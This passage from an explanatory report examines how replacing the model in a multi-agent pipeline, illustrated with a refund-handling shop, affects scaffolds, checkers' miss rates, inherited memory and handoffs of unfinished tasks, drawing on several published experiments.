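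If the scaffold no longer helps, the shop can remove parts of it. It should first separate corrections for the old model from the shop's own rules. A cap on refunds may never take effect during testing, but it protects the shop whichever model is running. The limit on repeated searches exists only because of the old researcher, so it is a candidate for removal. Telling the two apart is easier if someone recorded why each part was added. Lbath and colleagues' software records the reason for each set of edits and its test results.

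Removing a scaffold's parts one at a time can mislead, because they often depend on one another. An instruction to finish only after a successful test, for example, is of little use to an agent that can't edit the code reliably. In Gemma-4-E4B's scaffold, removing the code-editing tool lowered the score by 20.2 points, the code-viewing tool by 18.2, the memory notes by 17.8 and the testing tool by 9.2. Restoring the original instructions lowered it by 35.5. These losses add up to about 101 points, although the whole scaffold had raised the score by only 36.1. The shop should therefore also test removing related parts together.

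The third choice is to optimize the scaffold again for the new model, starting from either the old scaffold or the basic one. Wang and colleagues tried both, with two more rounds of optimization. For each new model, the best result came from starting with an old scaffold, but they tried ten old scaffolds and started from the basic one only twice, which favors the old ones. The comparison is fairer for the two optimizers they ran from both starting points, where starting from the old scaffold gave the better result in three of four cases. Re-optimization sometimes made results worse. With DeepSeek, both runs that started from the basic scaffold ended below its original 28.1%, at 24.4% and 23.2%.

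Edits to a scaffold often do harm even when the model stays the same. Across 18 optimization runs, Wang and colleagues found that edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that held up when they reran the task. Park and colleagues' optimizer raised its scaffold's success rate from 53.0% to 62.0% when it tested edits on separate tasks and reviewed its earlier changes. Without those steps, its edits lowered the rate to 50.6%.

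Park and colleagues describe one harmful edit from the run without those steps. The optimizer added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of its ordinary message tool. This disrupted many unrelated tasks, and the share of tasks that the original scaffold had solved but the edited one failed rose from 8% to 22%.

Lbath and colleagues' software guards against such edits with a test called a gate. The gate runs the current scaffold and each proposed one several times on 40 separate tasks. The best proposal must then beat the current scaffold again in fresh runs, because it may have won the first comparison by luck. In the builds for the two Gemma models, the gate rejected the proposals in 17 of 22 rounds.

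The kind of edit matters too. Park and colleagues found that changes to code, such as a new tool, fixed about as many failures as changes to text (55% and 58%) but caused about half as many regressions (8% and 17%). They tested only one model, so the result doesn't establish that code changes keep working better after an upgrade, but it is consistent with what happened to Qwen's editing tool.

The calls to Claude for re-optimizing for Gemma-4-31B cost about $22 and took 85 minutes, not counting the cost of running Gemma. Wang and colleagues' full optimization runs each took 15 to 47 hours and more than 1,000 agent runs. Both methods need many tasks with outcomes that software can check, which the shop has for refund amounts but not for the tone of a reply.

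A pipeline adds the problem of deciding which agent's scaffold to edit. Qiu and colleagues give each agent its own optimizer, which can edit only that agent's scaffold. The last agent's optimizer receives the task result, makes its edits and sends feedback to the optimizers of the agents before it. On the household tasks, this design reached 69.7%, compared with 45.0% for a single optimizer that edited all four agents at once, although the single optimizer did slightly better on a shopping task. If the shop replaced only its writer's model, it could use this design to re-optimize only the writer's scaffold. Qiu and colleagues haven't tested that, because they didn't re-optimize any scaffolds after changing the model.

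## How one agent's changed behavior affects the rest of the pipeline

After an upgrade, the pipeline as a whole may do worse even if nearly every agent does better in its own tests. Agents work on what other agents send them and rely on one another to catch mistakes, so a change in one can help or hurt the rest.

### Better stages and a worse pipeline

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a pipeline has six stages in sequence, and each stage handles 97% of its cases correctly. If a case comes out right only when every stage gets it right, and the stages fail independently, the pipeline's success rate is

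$$0.97^6 \approx 83\%$$

An upgrade then raises five stages to 99% and lowers the sixth to 85%:

$$0.99^5 \times 0.85 \approx 81\%$$

Five of the six stages have improved, but the pipeline gets slightly worse.

If stages are independent, a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Real stages probably aren't independent, since a blurry receipt can confuse both the researcher and the checker. If the old stages all failed on the same 3% of cases, the old pipeline would succeed 97% of the time. If no two of them ever failed on the same case, it would succeed 82% of the time. The corresponding figures for the new pipeline are 85% and 80%. The upgrade could therefore have changed the success rate by anything from a 17-point fall to a 3-point rise. The operator can't tell which from the six separate pass rates and has to run the whole pipeline to find out.

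The calculation also assumes that no stage repairs an earlier stage's mistake, which is the checker's main job.

### A better writer and a checker that misses more

Suppose the shop's writer proposes a wrong refund in 10% of cases and the checker misses 20% of those errors, so the shop pays a wrong refund in 2% of cases. The upgraded writer is wrong in only 6% of cases, but the checker now runs on the same model and misses half of the errors, so the shop pays a wrong refund in 3% of cases. For every 1,000 cases, the writer makes 40 fewer mistakes, but the shop pays 10 more wrong refunds. The upgrade would reduce wrong refunds only if the checker missed less than a third of the new writer's errors.

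These numbers are invented too, but there is good evidence that a checker's miss rate depends on which model produced the work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers followed this pattern in all three subjects.

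Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which produces a convincing wrong answer. In the Qwen2.5-72B example, the checker's miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. At those rates, the stronger model would have to make about 60% fewer mistakes just to keep the number that escape unchanged. (The researchers measured these rates on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so they may be higher than on ordinary work.)

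A checker can also remove much of a better worker's advantage. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B outscored the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead was only 2.5 points. If the shop upgrades only its writer, the final refunds may improve much less than the writer does when tested alone.

The shop could easily overlook a rise in the checker's miss rate if it tests the new checker on a stored set of flawed drafts. The old writer produced those drafts, and the new checker may catch more of their errors than the old checker did, even while it misses more of the new writer's. The test set needs to include errors made by the new writer.

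### How often models make the same errors

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models as both workers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. Their main measure was verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

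This example assumes that the shop's checker approves every correct draft. Before the upgrade, it approves 90 correct drafts and two wrong ones out of every 100, so checking raises the share of correct drafts from 90% to 97.8%, a gain of 7.8 points. After the upgrade, it approves 94 correct drafts and three wrong ones, so checking raises the share from 94% to 96.9%, a gain of 2.9 points.

Lu and colleagues found that checking produced the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked answers from other model families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. If a pipeline always uses the same model for its writer and checker, the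 check may therefore become less useful as the model gets stronger.

One likely reason is that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors are then mostly ones the model has already missed, and the same model is unlikely to catch them on a second look.

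Using models from different companies helps, but their errors also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
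| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about eight. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. In one case, a Google model and another company's model chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

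These percentages cover only cases where both models were wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, so they aren't miss rates for a checker. But Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges and scored other models' answers by whether they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

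Together, the two studies support choosing a checker from a different family, but they also suggest that this protection may weaken as models improve. Because the studies used models that are now old, the shop should measure the overlap between its own two candidates.

Some pipelines use disagreement between models as a warning sign, and an upgrade can weaken that too. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how well a second model's reaction to an answer predicts whether the answer is right. The score, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. With Mistral-7B as the second model, one measure of disagreement scored 0.88 when OLMo-7B gave the answers and 0.67 when the more accurate Qwen-7B did. Qwen-7B's own uncertainty predicted its mistakes better, at 0.82. Another disagreement measure fell by less, and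 it rose slightly when Llama-3-8B was the second model. An operator who sends cases to a person whenever two agents disagree should check that the rule still finds mistakes after an upgrade.

### What changes in the messages and the division of labor

The checker's problem is an example of a more general effect. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu et al., 2026) studied teams of small models that take turns adding messages to a shared conversation. Changing one agent changes its messages, so the other agents have to respond to conversations unlike those they were trained on.

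The mismatch can build up when an operator adjusts the agents one at a time using old records. Suppose each adjustment shifts the conversation by at most $s$. By the time the operator reaches the third agent, two earlier agents have changed, and records from before the first change are out of date by up to $2s$. For $n$ agents, the mismatches add up to

$$0 + s + 2s + \dots + (n-1)s = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,s$$

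The buildup is $6s$ for four agents and $28s$ for eight, and collecting new records after each adjustment prevents it. Teams of eight small Qwen3 models scored 87.9% on a mathematics test with new records, compared with 58.7% with old ones.

Xie and colleagues adjusted their agents by further training, whereas the shop would edit prompts. Their result is still another reason to repair the earlier agents first, then repair the later ones using the earlier agents' new output.

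The agent that assigns the work probably has the widest influence. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents. Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change the subagents' behavior. In an early version, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early agents also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

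Anthropic responded with more detailed rules for delegation. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. The rules call for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple factual question, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison.

This is a first-hand account from an operator, but it concerns changes to the lead agent in general and gives no measurements from a model upgrade. A new model could plausibly cause the same problems. If the shop's new planner writes shorter instructions, the old researcher may guess wrongly at what was left out. A new researcher that takes instructions literally may do less when the old planner's instructions are loose. Anthropic's lead agent also waits for a group of subagents to finish, so one subagent that takes many more steps after an upgrade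 can delay everything else.

An upgrade may also remove the original reason for dividing the work. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) analyzes mathematically when several copies of one model can produce something that a single copy can't. In its theory, an operator can steer a model only roughly through its prompt, and the model's abilities limit what it can produce. Combining outputs helps only if it gets around one of these limits. For example, if every copy includes some invented references in its reading lists, keeping only the references that appear on two lists might produce a clean list that no single copy could write.

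If the new model rarely invents references, the second copy adds cost but little benefit. If both copies now invent the same references, comparing their lists won't remove them. Some teams reorganize their pipelines for reasons like these. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, builders describe changing which models they use and how they route tasks among them as models improve.

### Upgrading one agent or all of them

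Testing one upgrade at a time can miss a problem that appears only when two agents change together. Suppose the shop's old writer and checker run on models from different companies, and the shop is considering one new model for both. The table adds two more invented miss rates to the earlier illustration.

| | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Old writer, wrong in 10% of cases** | Misses 20% of errors, so 2.0% of cases escape | Misses 10%, so 1.0% escape |
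| **New writer, wrong in 6% of cases** | Misses 30%, so 1.8% escape | Misses 50%, so 3.0% escape |

Upgrading either the writer or the checker alone reduces the number of wrong refunds, but upgrading both increases it. The new checker is better than the old one at finding the old writer's mistakes, but worse at finding mistakes that it would make itself. If the shop compared only the all-old and all-new pipelines, it would detect the increase but not learn that keeping the old checker would avoid it.

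Upgrading only one agent makes a regression easier to trace and can preserve useful differences between models, but agents fitted to the old model's messages then receive the new model's. If all the agents are upgraded at once, they may share the new model's way of writing and reading instructions, but every prompt and scaffold then runs on a model it was not built for. Several causes of failure can also appear at the same time.

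Changing one model at a time can also miss good combinations. In the table task from Chen and colleagues, one model was good at finding the question and another at answering it. If a pipeline starts with each model in the wrong role, replacing either one still leaves one bad step. The final score barely moves, so an operator who judges by that score would reject both changes. Chen and colleagues found that a search that judged single changes by the final score got stuck at a low score. Their own method also changes one model at a time, but it scores each agent's output as well as the final answer, and it found the right combination. It is therefore still worth testing individual agents as well as the whole pipeline.

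Very few controlled experiments have changed the models in a working team. In *TeamTR*, Xie and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 agents of different sizes together for 20 rounds, then replaced the smallest with the much stronger Qwen3-8B. The team's score on competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18%, then recovered slowly with more training. When the researchers first trained the new agent on 500 sample conversations to respond more like the one it replaced, the score fell much less and ended higher.

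The stronger agent clearly made the team worse, but part of the drop in performance may have come from replacing a jointly trained agent with one that wasn't. The shop's agents were never trained together, so the effect on them could be smaller. The shop would also find the remedy harder to copy, because a customer usually can't retrain a provider's model to imitate its predecessor.

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared different mixes of models in three-agent teams. Three Qwen3-4B agents averaged 50.7% across four tests. Teams with two Qwen3-4B agents and one larger model averaged 50.4% when the larger model was a Llama model twice the size, and 52.1% when it was Qwen3-8B. A team averaged only 47.3% when its two Qwen3-4B agents reasoned at length and its Qwen3-8B agent did not. The researchers trained every team, so these results show how well the models worked together after training,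 not immediately after a model was replaced.

In the experiment described earlier, Qiu and colleagues replaced all four agents at once, but they did not compare this with replacing only one. No study discussed here compares the two approaches on a deployed pipeline as it moves from one version of a provider's model to the next.

The shop can run a version of the missing experiment itself. Running each of the four agents on either the old or the new model gives 16 combinations, but the shop can start with seven: all old, all new, each agent new on its own, and the writer and checker new together. Small differences take many runs to detect, so it makes sense to concentrate on cases where a wrong refund would be expensive.

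### When agents exchange numbers instead of text

In some experimental systems, agents exchange their models' internal numerical representations, which saves the time spent writing and rereading text. A small trained component, called an interface, converts one model's numbers into a form the next model can use. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to an existing interface when the sending agent's model changes.

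The sender read a mathematics problem or a household task from a text simulation. The receiver had to give the answer or the next action, using only the sender's numbers and a fixed instruction. The researchers used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and replaced the sender's model but kept the receiver and the interface. The last column shows the results with LatBridge, their own system, which uses interfaces trained for the models in use.

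| Task | Receiver | Original sender | No message | New sender, old interface | LatBridge, matched interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 12.5% to 16.5% |
| Mathematics | Llama | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.0% to 18.0% |
| Household | Qwen | 23.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 22.4% to 33.6% |
| Household | Llama | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% to 32.8% |

With the old interface, the new sender's messages provided only 1.5% to 10% of the original benefit in mathematics and none of it on household tasks. On 200 mathematics problems, even 10% of the benefit is only about one more correct answer.

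LatBridge places a third model, the Bridge, between the sender and receiver, with one interface on each side. When the sender changes, the operator trains only a new interface on that side, leaving all three models unchanged. This restored accuracy to roughly its original level or higher.

Those scores don't measure how much of the sender's information reached the receiver, because the Bridge also receives the task and can work on it itself. LatBridge's faster mode builds the receiver's input directly from the task prompt, and its scores are identical whichever model is the sender. It still averaged higher than the standard mode, with 18.0% against 14.8% in mathematics and 36.6% against 27.3% on household tasks. The sender's side does seem to matter in the standard mode, where removing the sender's interface cut accuracy from 11.0% to 2.5% in one mathematics setup and from 22.4% to zero in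 one household setup.

An interface fitted to one model's internal numbers can fail almost completely with another model. Text messages fail less abruptly because any current model can read ordinary language, including messages from a model it has never been paired with. A change of wording may alter what the receiving model does in some cases but not in others.

This also makes the failure harder to notice. Suppose the shop's old researcher always wrote "no photo on file" when a customer sent none, and the new one mentions only what it finds. The checker receives a clear, accurate message and approves a claim it would once have questioned. No software reports an error, and most refunds are still correct.

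Text is easier to check than numerical messages once someone suspects a problem, because a person can read it. Zhu and colleagues warn that numerical messages are hard to interpret, and that a wrong final answer may not show which agent or interface caused it. With text, the shop can compare the old and new researchers' messages for the same claim and find the missing sentence.

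## What the new model does with inherited memory and unfinished work

An upgrade also leaves the new model with text that the old model wrote. The shop's memory holds a year of notes about customers and past disputes, and some refund cases will be half finished on the day of the upgrade. The operator has to decide which of this material to pass on and in what form.

### Writer, reader and embedder

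Goyal and Ray divide a memory system into components that an upgrade can change separately. The writer is the model that turns events into stored memory, and the reader is the model that later uses this memory to answer a question. The embedder, usually a separate and smaller model, converts each stored passage and each new question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

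When the shop replaces its language model, the new model reads from the whole store, but the old model wrote everything stored before that day. The embedder can stay the same.

Goyal and Ray compared four common formats for the store:

| Format | What the store contains | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The full transcript, which the reader processes every time | Every message in every past case |
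| Retrieved passages | The transcript in short pieces, with a search that returns eight per question | A few lines from a complaint in March |
| Free-form notes | Summaries that the writer composes within a size limit | "Second broken item this year, annoyed about delays" |
| Fixed-schema records | Facts in fields that every model must use | Customer 881; refunds this year; 2 |

They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, including questions about facts that had changed or that conflicted. The answers were random codes, so a model could not guess them from its training and software could score them exactly. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes and records for every history. Each model then answered the questions using both models' notes and records.

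### Notes are only as good as their writer

The fixed-schema records worked equally well whichever model had written them, but the notes did not.

| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own store | Accuracy with the other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |

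To express how much survives when model $B$ inherits a store from model $A$, Goyal and Ray calculate retained performance:

$$\text{retained performance}(A \to B) = \frac{s(A,B) - c}{s(B,B) - c}$$

Here $s(W,R)$ is the accuracy when $W$ wrote the store and $R$ reads it, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is effectively zero in this test. For Qwen with Llama's notes, the result is 33.9/47.2, or 0.72, so Qwen keeps 72% of the accuracy it would have had with its own notes. For Llama with Qwen's notes, it is 47.5/37.6, or 1.26, so Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

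Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and 34% to 38% with Llama's, so accuracy depended mostly on which model had written the notes. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the facts needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's notes were longer. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help, which also suggests that the problem was missing facts rather than unfamiliar wording.

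Retained performance compares the new model using the old model's notes with the new model using its own notes, whereas an operator will usually compare the new system with the old one. By that comparison, upgrading from Llama to Qwen would have lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen was much better at answering from the raw history (91.1% against 71.2%). Accuracy fell because Llama's notes no longer contained the information Qwen needed.

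The fixed-schema records transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed the fields to fit the events in their histories. A real shop won't know every question in advance, and it will lose any fact that has no field. The models were also small, similar in size and from different companies, so the numbers don't predict what happens between two versions of one provider's model.

Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions, each of an effect larger than five percentage points. Two of them failed:

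| Prediction | Measured effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose performance when a different model reads them | −1.5 points | Not supported |
| Notes lose more than fixed-schema records do | −1.5 points | Not supported |
| A half-migrated search index is less accurate than a fully rebuilt one | +7.0 points | Supported |
| Repairing notes from the original history works better than repairing them from the notes alone | +8.9 points | Supported |

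The failed predictions were about the average over both directions, in which Qwen's loss and Llama's gain canceled out. An operator upgrades in only one direction, so the average is of little use for predicting the effect of a particular upgrade, and the operator has to test the direction it plans to take.

### Half-migrated indexes and failed repairs

A team that replaces its language model may also install a better embedder. The new embedder's vectors aren't comparable with the old one's, so the team has to re-embed every stored passage. Goyal and Ray used two versions of one embedder to test the effect of re-embedding only half the passages. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 54.5% with a fully rebuilt one and 47.5% with the half-converted one, which captured 42% of the possible gain.

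Mixing vectors from the two versions is an easy mistake to miss because the vectors have the same length, so the database accepts them and returns results without an error. It is safer to build the new index separately and switch to it once it is complete, which in these tests cost about a cent per history.

Notes are much harder to repair. Goyal and Ray asked the new model to improve the old notes without the original history. In both directions, and for all 48 histories, its accuracy stayed below 90% of what it achieved with its own notes. When given the original history, Qwen reached that threshold for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76 each. Llama reached it for none because it always hit its output limit before finishing.

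Llama probably failed without the history because it damaged Qwen's notes, which had already given it better results than its own. In a related test, it dropped exact identifiers from 46% of the notes it rewrote. The shop should therefore check that old notes are the problem before asking a new model to improve them.

One way to check is to give the new model the correct evidence and see whether it answers correctly. When Goyal and Ray did this, they traced about 80% of the errors with notes to facts the writer had omitted or garbled. With retrieved passages, about 81% came from searches that failed to find the right passage. The reader caused less than a fifth of the errors in either format, so replacing it would have fixed few of them.

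They also tried a quick check of 20 questions per history. Its accuracy differed from the accuracy on the remaining questions by about ten points on average, so it can reveal an obviously bad migration but can't confirm a good one. The shop's most useful precaution is to keep the original messages as long as its privacy rules allow, since no later model can recover a fact from notes that omit it.

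### Lessons that suit only their author

Some agents also store advice on how to do their work, and a stronger model's advice doesn't always help a weaker one. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B advice drawn from past solutions to mathematics problems. The model solved 52.2% of new problems without advice and 60.0% with its own, but only 50.6% with advice from the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. On a programming test, the larger model's advice lowered the 7B model's score from 42.7% to 34.1%.

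Chang and colleagues suggest that such memory mixes useful knowledge with the habits of the model that wrote it, such as relying on a method that a smaller model can't carry out. To fix this, they compare different models' attempts at the same problem and store only rules that separate good attempts from bad ones. With these rules, the 7B model solved 67.0%.

General advice seems to transfer better. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents short lessons from other kinds of programming task, such as writing a quick test before submitting a fix. GPT-5-mini's average success rate on three benchmarks was 51.5% without lessons, 51.8% with lessons from DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with lessons from Qwen3-Coder and 54.3% with its own. The other two models also did at least as well with their own lessons as with GPT-5-mini's. These differences are small, and some may be noise. Detailed records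 of past commands helped less than general lessons, partly because agents copied commands into settings where they didn't work.

Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a small model that handles images and text did slightly better with other models' memories than with its own, while larger models did about the same or slightly worse.

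A team can also train software to convert memory between models. *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained one converter to adapt what a model stores and another to adapt what the next model reads. The converters beat the other memory methods tried, but only on question-answering tasks. More simply, the shop can run its test cases with and without the old model's advice and delete the advice if it doesn't help.

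### Taking over a half-finished task

A handoff occurs when one model takes over work that another began. If the upgrade happens while an agent is partway through a case, the new model may inherit the agent's whole record, including its reasoning, tool calls and mistakes.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on this in *The Handoff Tax*. They ran coding agents 58,000 times on 500 real software problems, using a cheaper and a stronger model from both Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol). In most runs, they switched models at one of seven points partway through. The new model always kept the files its predecessor had edited, but the researchers varied how much of the record of its predecessor's work it received.

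They measured how much of the quality gap between the two models each method recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}}}$$

$R$ is the share of problems solved after the switch, and the other two terms are the shares each model solves alone. Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over with Haiku's full record, it solved 69.2%, which closes a little under half of the gap between the two models. The table gives the recovery and the average cost per problem, including the first model's work.

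| What the new model receives | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files and full record | 47%, $1.61 | 36%, $0.36 | 50%, $0.51 | 79%, $0.41 |
| Edited files and a summary by the old model | 60%, $0.75 | 40%, $0.27 | 56%, $0.52 | 72%, $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 64%, $0.81 | 84%, $0.50 | 28%, $0.59 | 53%, $0.43 |
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 100%, $0.90 | 100%, $0.51 | Not tested | Not tested |

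The first two columns are closer to a typical upgrade, because the new model is the stronger one. In both, the strong model did better without its predecessor's record than with it. It did better still when it started again from the original files, so the weaker model's half-finished edits were holding it back too. (Ganz and colleagues calculated the fresh-start results from separate runs of each model, so the 100% is true by definition.)

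For the Claude pair, restarting was also much cheaper than continuing with the full record. An agent's model processes the record again at every step, and Haiku's records were long because it typically took about 80 steps to finish a problem. Judging by the averages, Opus needed about 27 steps to finish from Haiku's record and 31 when starting over. Continuing saved only four steps, but each step cost about 5.3 cents instead of 2.3.

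Luna's records were much shorter, at about 14 steps for a whole problem, so Sol could process them cheaply. For the GPT pair, restarting cost more than continuing with the full record ($0.51 against $0.36), but restarting solved 83.7% of the problems and continuing solved 67.5%.

A short warning that a different model had done the earlier work raised Opus's recovery from 48% to 55%, still below what it achieved with a summary or with the files alone.

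### Why the result reverses when a weaker model takes over

Removing the record made the results worse when Haiku took over from Opus, or Luna from Sol. This is probably because a record contains both guidance and mistakes. A weak model gains a plan it might not have found itself, whereas a strong model needs little guidance from a weaker one and may follow its mistakes. Without the record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, and Luna took twice as many, apparently because they had to rediscover what the stronger model already knew.

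*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) fits this explanation, though it at first seems to contradict Ganz and colleagues. It interrupted a Qwen coding agent at 181 points and had three small open models continue the work, with or without the agent's record. The full record raised the share of problems solved by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen itself, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. It also cut the typical number of actions and tool results by more than half. These results fit the explanation because none of the three models was clearly stronger than the agent that started the work, and Devstral, which gained the most from the record, was the weakest without it.

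Studies of pure reasoning support both halves of the explanation, with some complications. In *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), weaker models given the complete reasoning of stronger ones came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' accuracy on competition mathematics. Part of this is copying. When the weaker models had to answer immediately from part of the reasoning, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning themselves, 88% came before the answer appeared in the text, so incomplete reasoning was also useful.

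The help a model gets from inherited reasoning has limits. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, chose mathematics problems that models almost never solved alone and gave the models the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning. No model tested solved more than 9.2% of the problems shared by all of them.

Li and Goyal also inserted misleading reasoning into problems that 15 models could reliably solve. On average, the models recovered and solved 74.9% of the mathematics problems, but their results were only weakly related to general ability. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. Each model's misleading text came from its own work on a different question, so the test shows that strong models can follow bad reasoning but doesn't measure how often they follow a weaker model's reasoning.

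The coding result doesn't hold for every task. Ganz and colleagues also tested chats in which the user reveals requirements one at a time. Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over from Haiku with the full record, compared with 31% when Haiku took over from Opus. No model can complete such a task until the last requirement arrives, so having the stronger model last helps. In a web-search test, Sol recovered 96% of the gap with Luna's record, though a restart would have been cheaper. Refund cases often resemble the chats, because a customer may send the crucial photo last. The shop might therefore lose less from a full record than a coding team would.

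### Seventy-two switches between nine models

Ganz and colleagues paired models of clearly different strength. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every ordered pair of nine models from several companies. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and the other wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with a conversation written entirely by the second model, so a difference shows the effect of inheriting another model's replies.

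The study used 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage that stays in the prompt. In Multi-IF, it receives new instructions over three turns and must satisfy all of them. Nine models allow 72 possible switches from one model to another. Switching had a statistically significant effect in 16 cases on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, compared with about four expected by chance on each test.

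The effect of switching models depended on which model came first. On Multi-IF, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own, while GPT-5-nano did 9.6 points better after Haiku's. Across all pairs, the effects on this test ranged from −7.6 to +13.1 points. Some of the gains may reflect the first model's better replies, since the score also depends on the early turns.

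Switches among the three GPT-5 models had almost no effect on CoQA scores, between −0.5 and +1.3 points, but changed Multi-IF scores by −4.5 to +10.6 points. The CoQA results alone therefore don't show that upgrades within one family are safe. The matrix also includes one switch to a newer generation, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. It lowered the CoQA score by 1.5 points, which is borderline evidence of an effect, and raised the Multi-IF score by 1.0, which could easily be chance.

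Testing every pair is expensive, so Khraishi and colleagues looked for a simpler description. They model the effect of switching from $A$ to $B$ as

$$\Delta_{A \to B} \approx \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect of a switch, $\alpha_A$ is how much $A$'s replies help or hurt whichever model comes next, and $\beta_B$ is how well $B$ copes with other models' replies. For the switch from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek V3.2 on CoQA, it gives a loss of 3.3 points, and the measured loss was 4.5. The formula accounts for about 70% of the variation among pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

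The values of $\beta$ on the two tests were only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so a model that copes well with inherited conversations in one task may not do so in another. The shop therefore needs to test the model on its own tasks. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a "handoff regression" test before an upgrade, in which the operator replays the beginnings of real past conversations and has the new model continue them. An ordinary regression suite that starts every case from the beginning would miss problems with inherited conversations.

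### What to keep, convert or discard

These experiments suggest treating facts, finished actions and reasoning differently. Most of the harm came from facts a writer left out or from reasoning a stronger model didn't need, so a handoff can keep the facts and drop the reasoning.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda et al., 2026) compared ways to pass on the state of a task. GPT-5.4 took over 739 artificial tasks that GPT-5 had begun, such as changing the address on an order. It met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks when given a prose summary, 52.1% when given a structured list of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work, and 57.9% when given the full history. The full history probably worked best because these tasks depend more on details in the record than on how the first model reasoned.

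The list improved this score for all six models in the study. But when Li and colleagues also required the correct order status in one field, only GPT-5.4 still clearly did better with the list than with the last part of the conversation. The other five scored lower with the list, though most of those differences could be due to chance.

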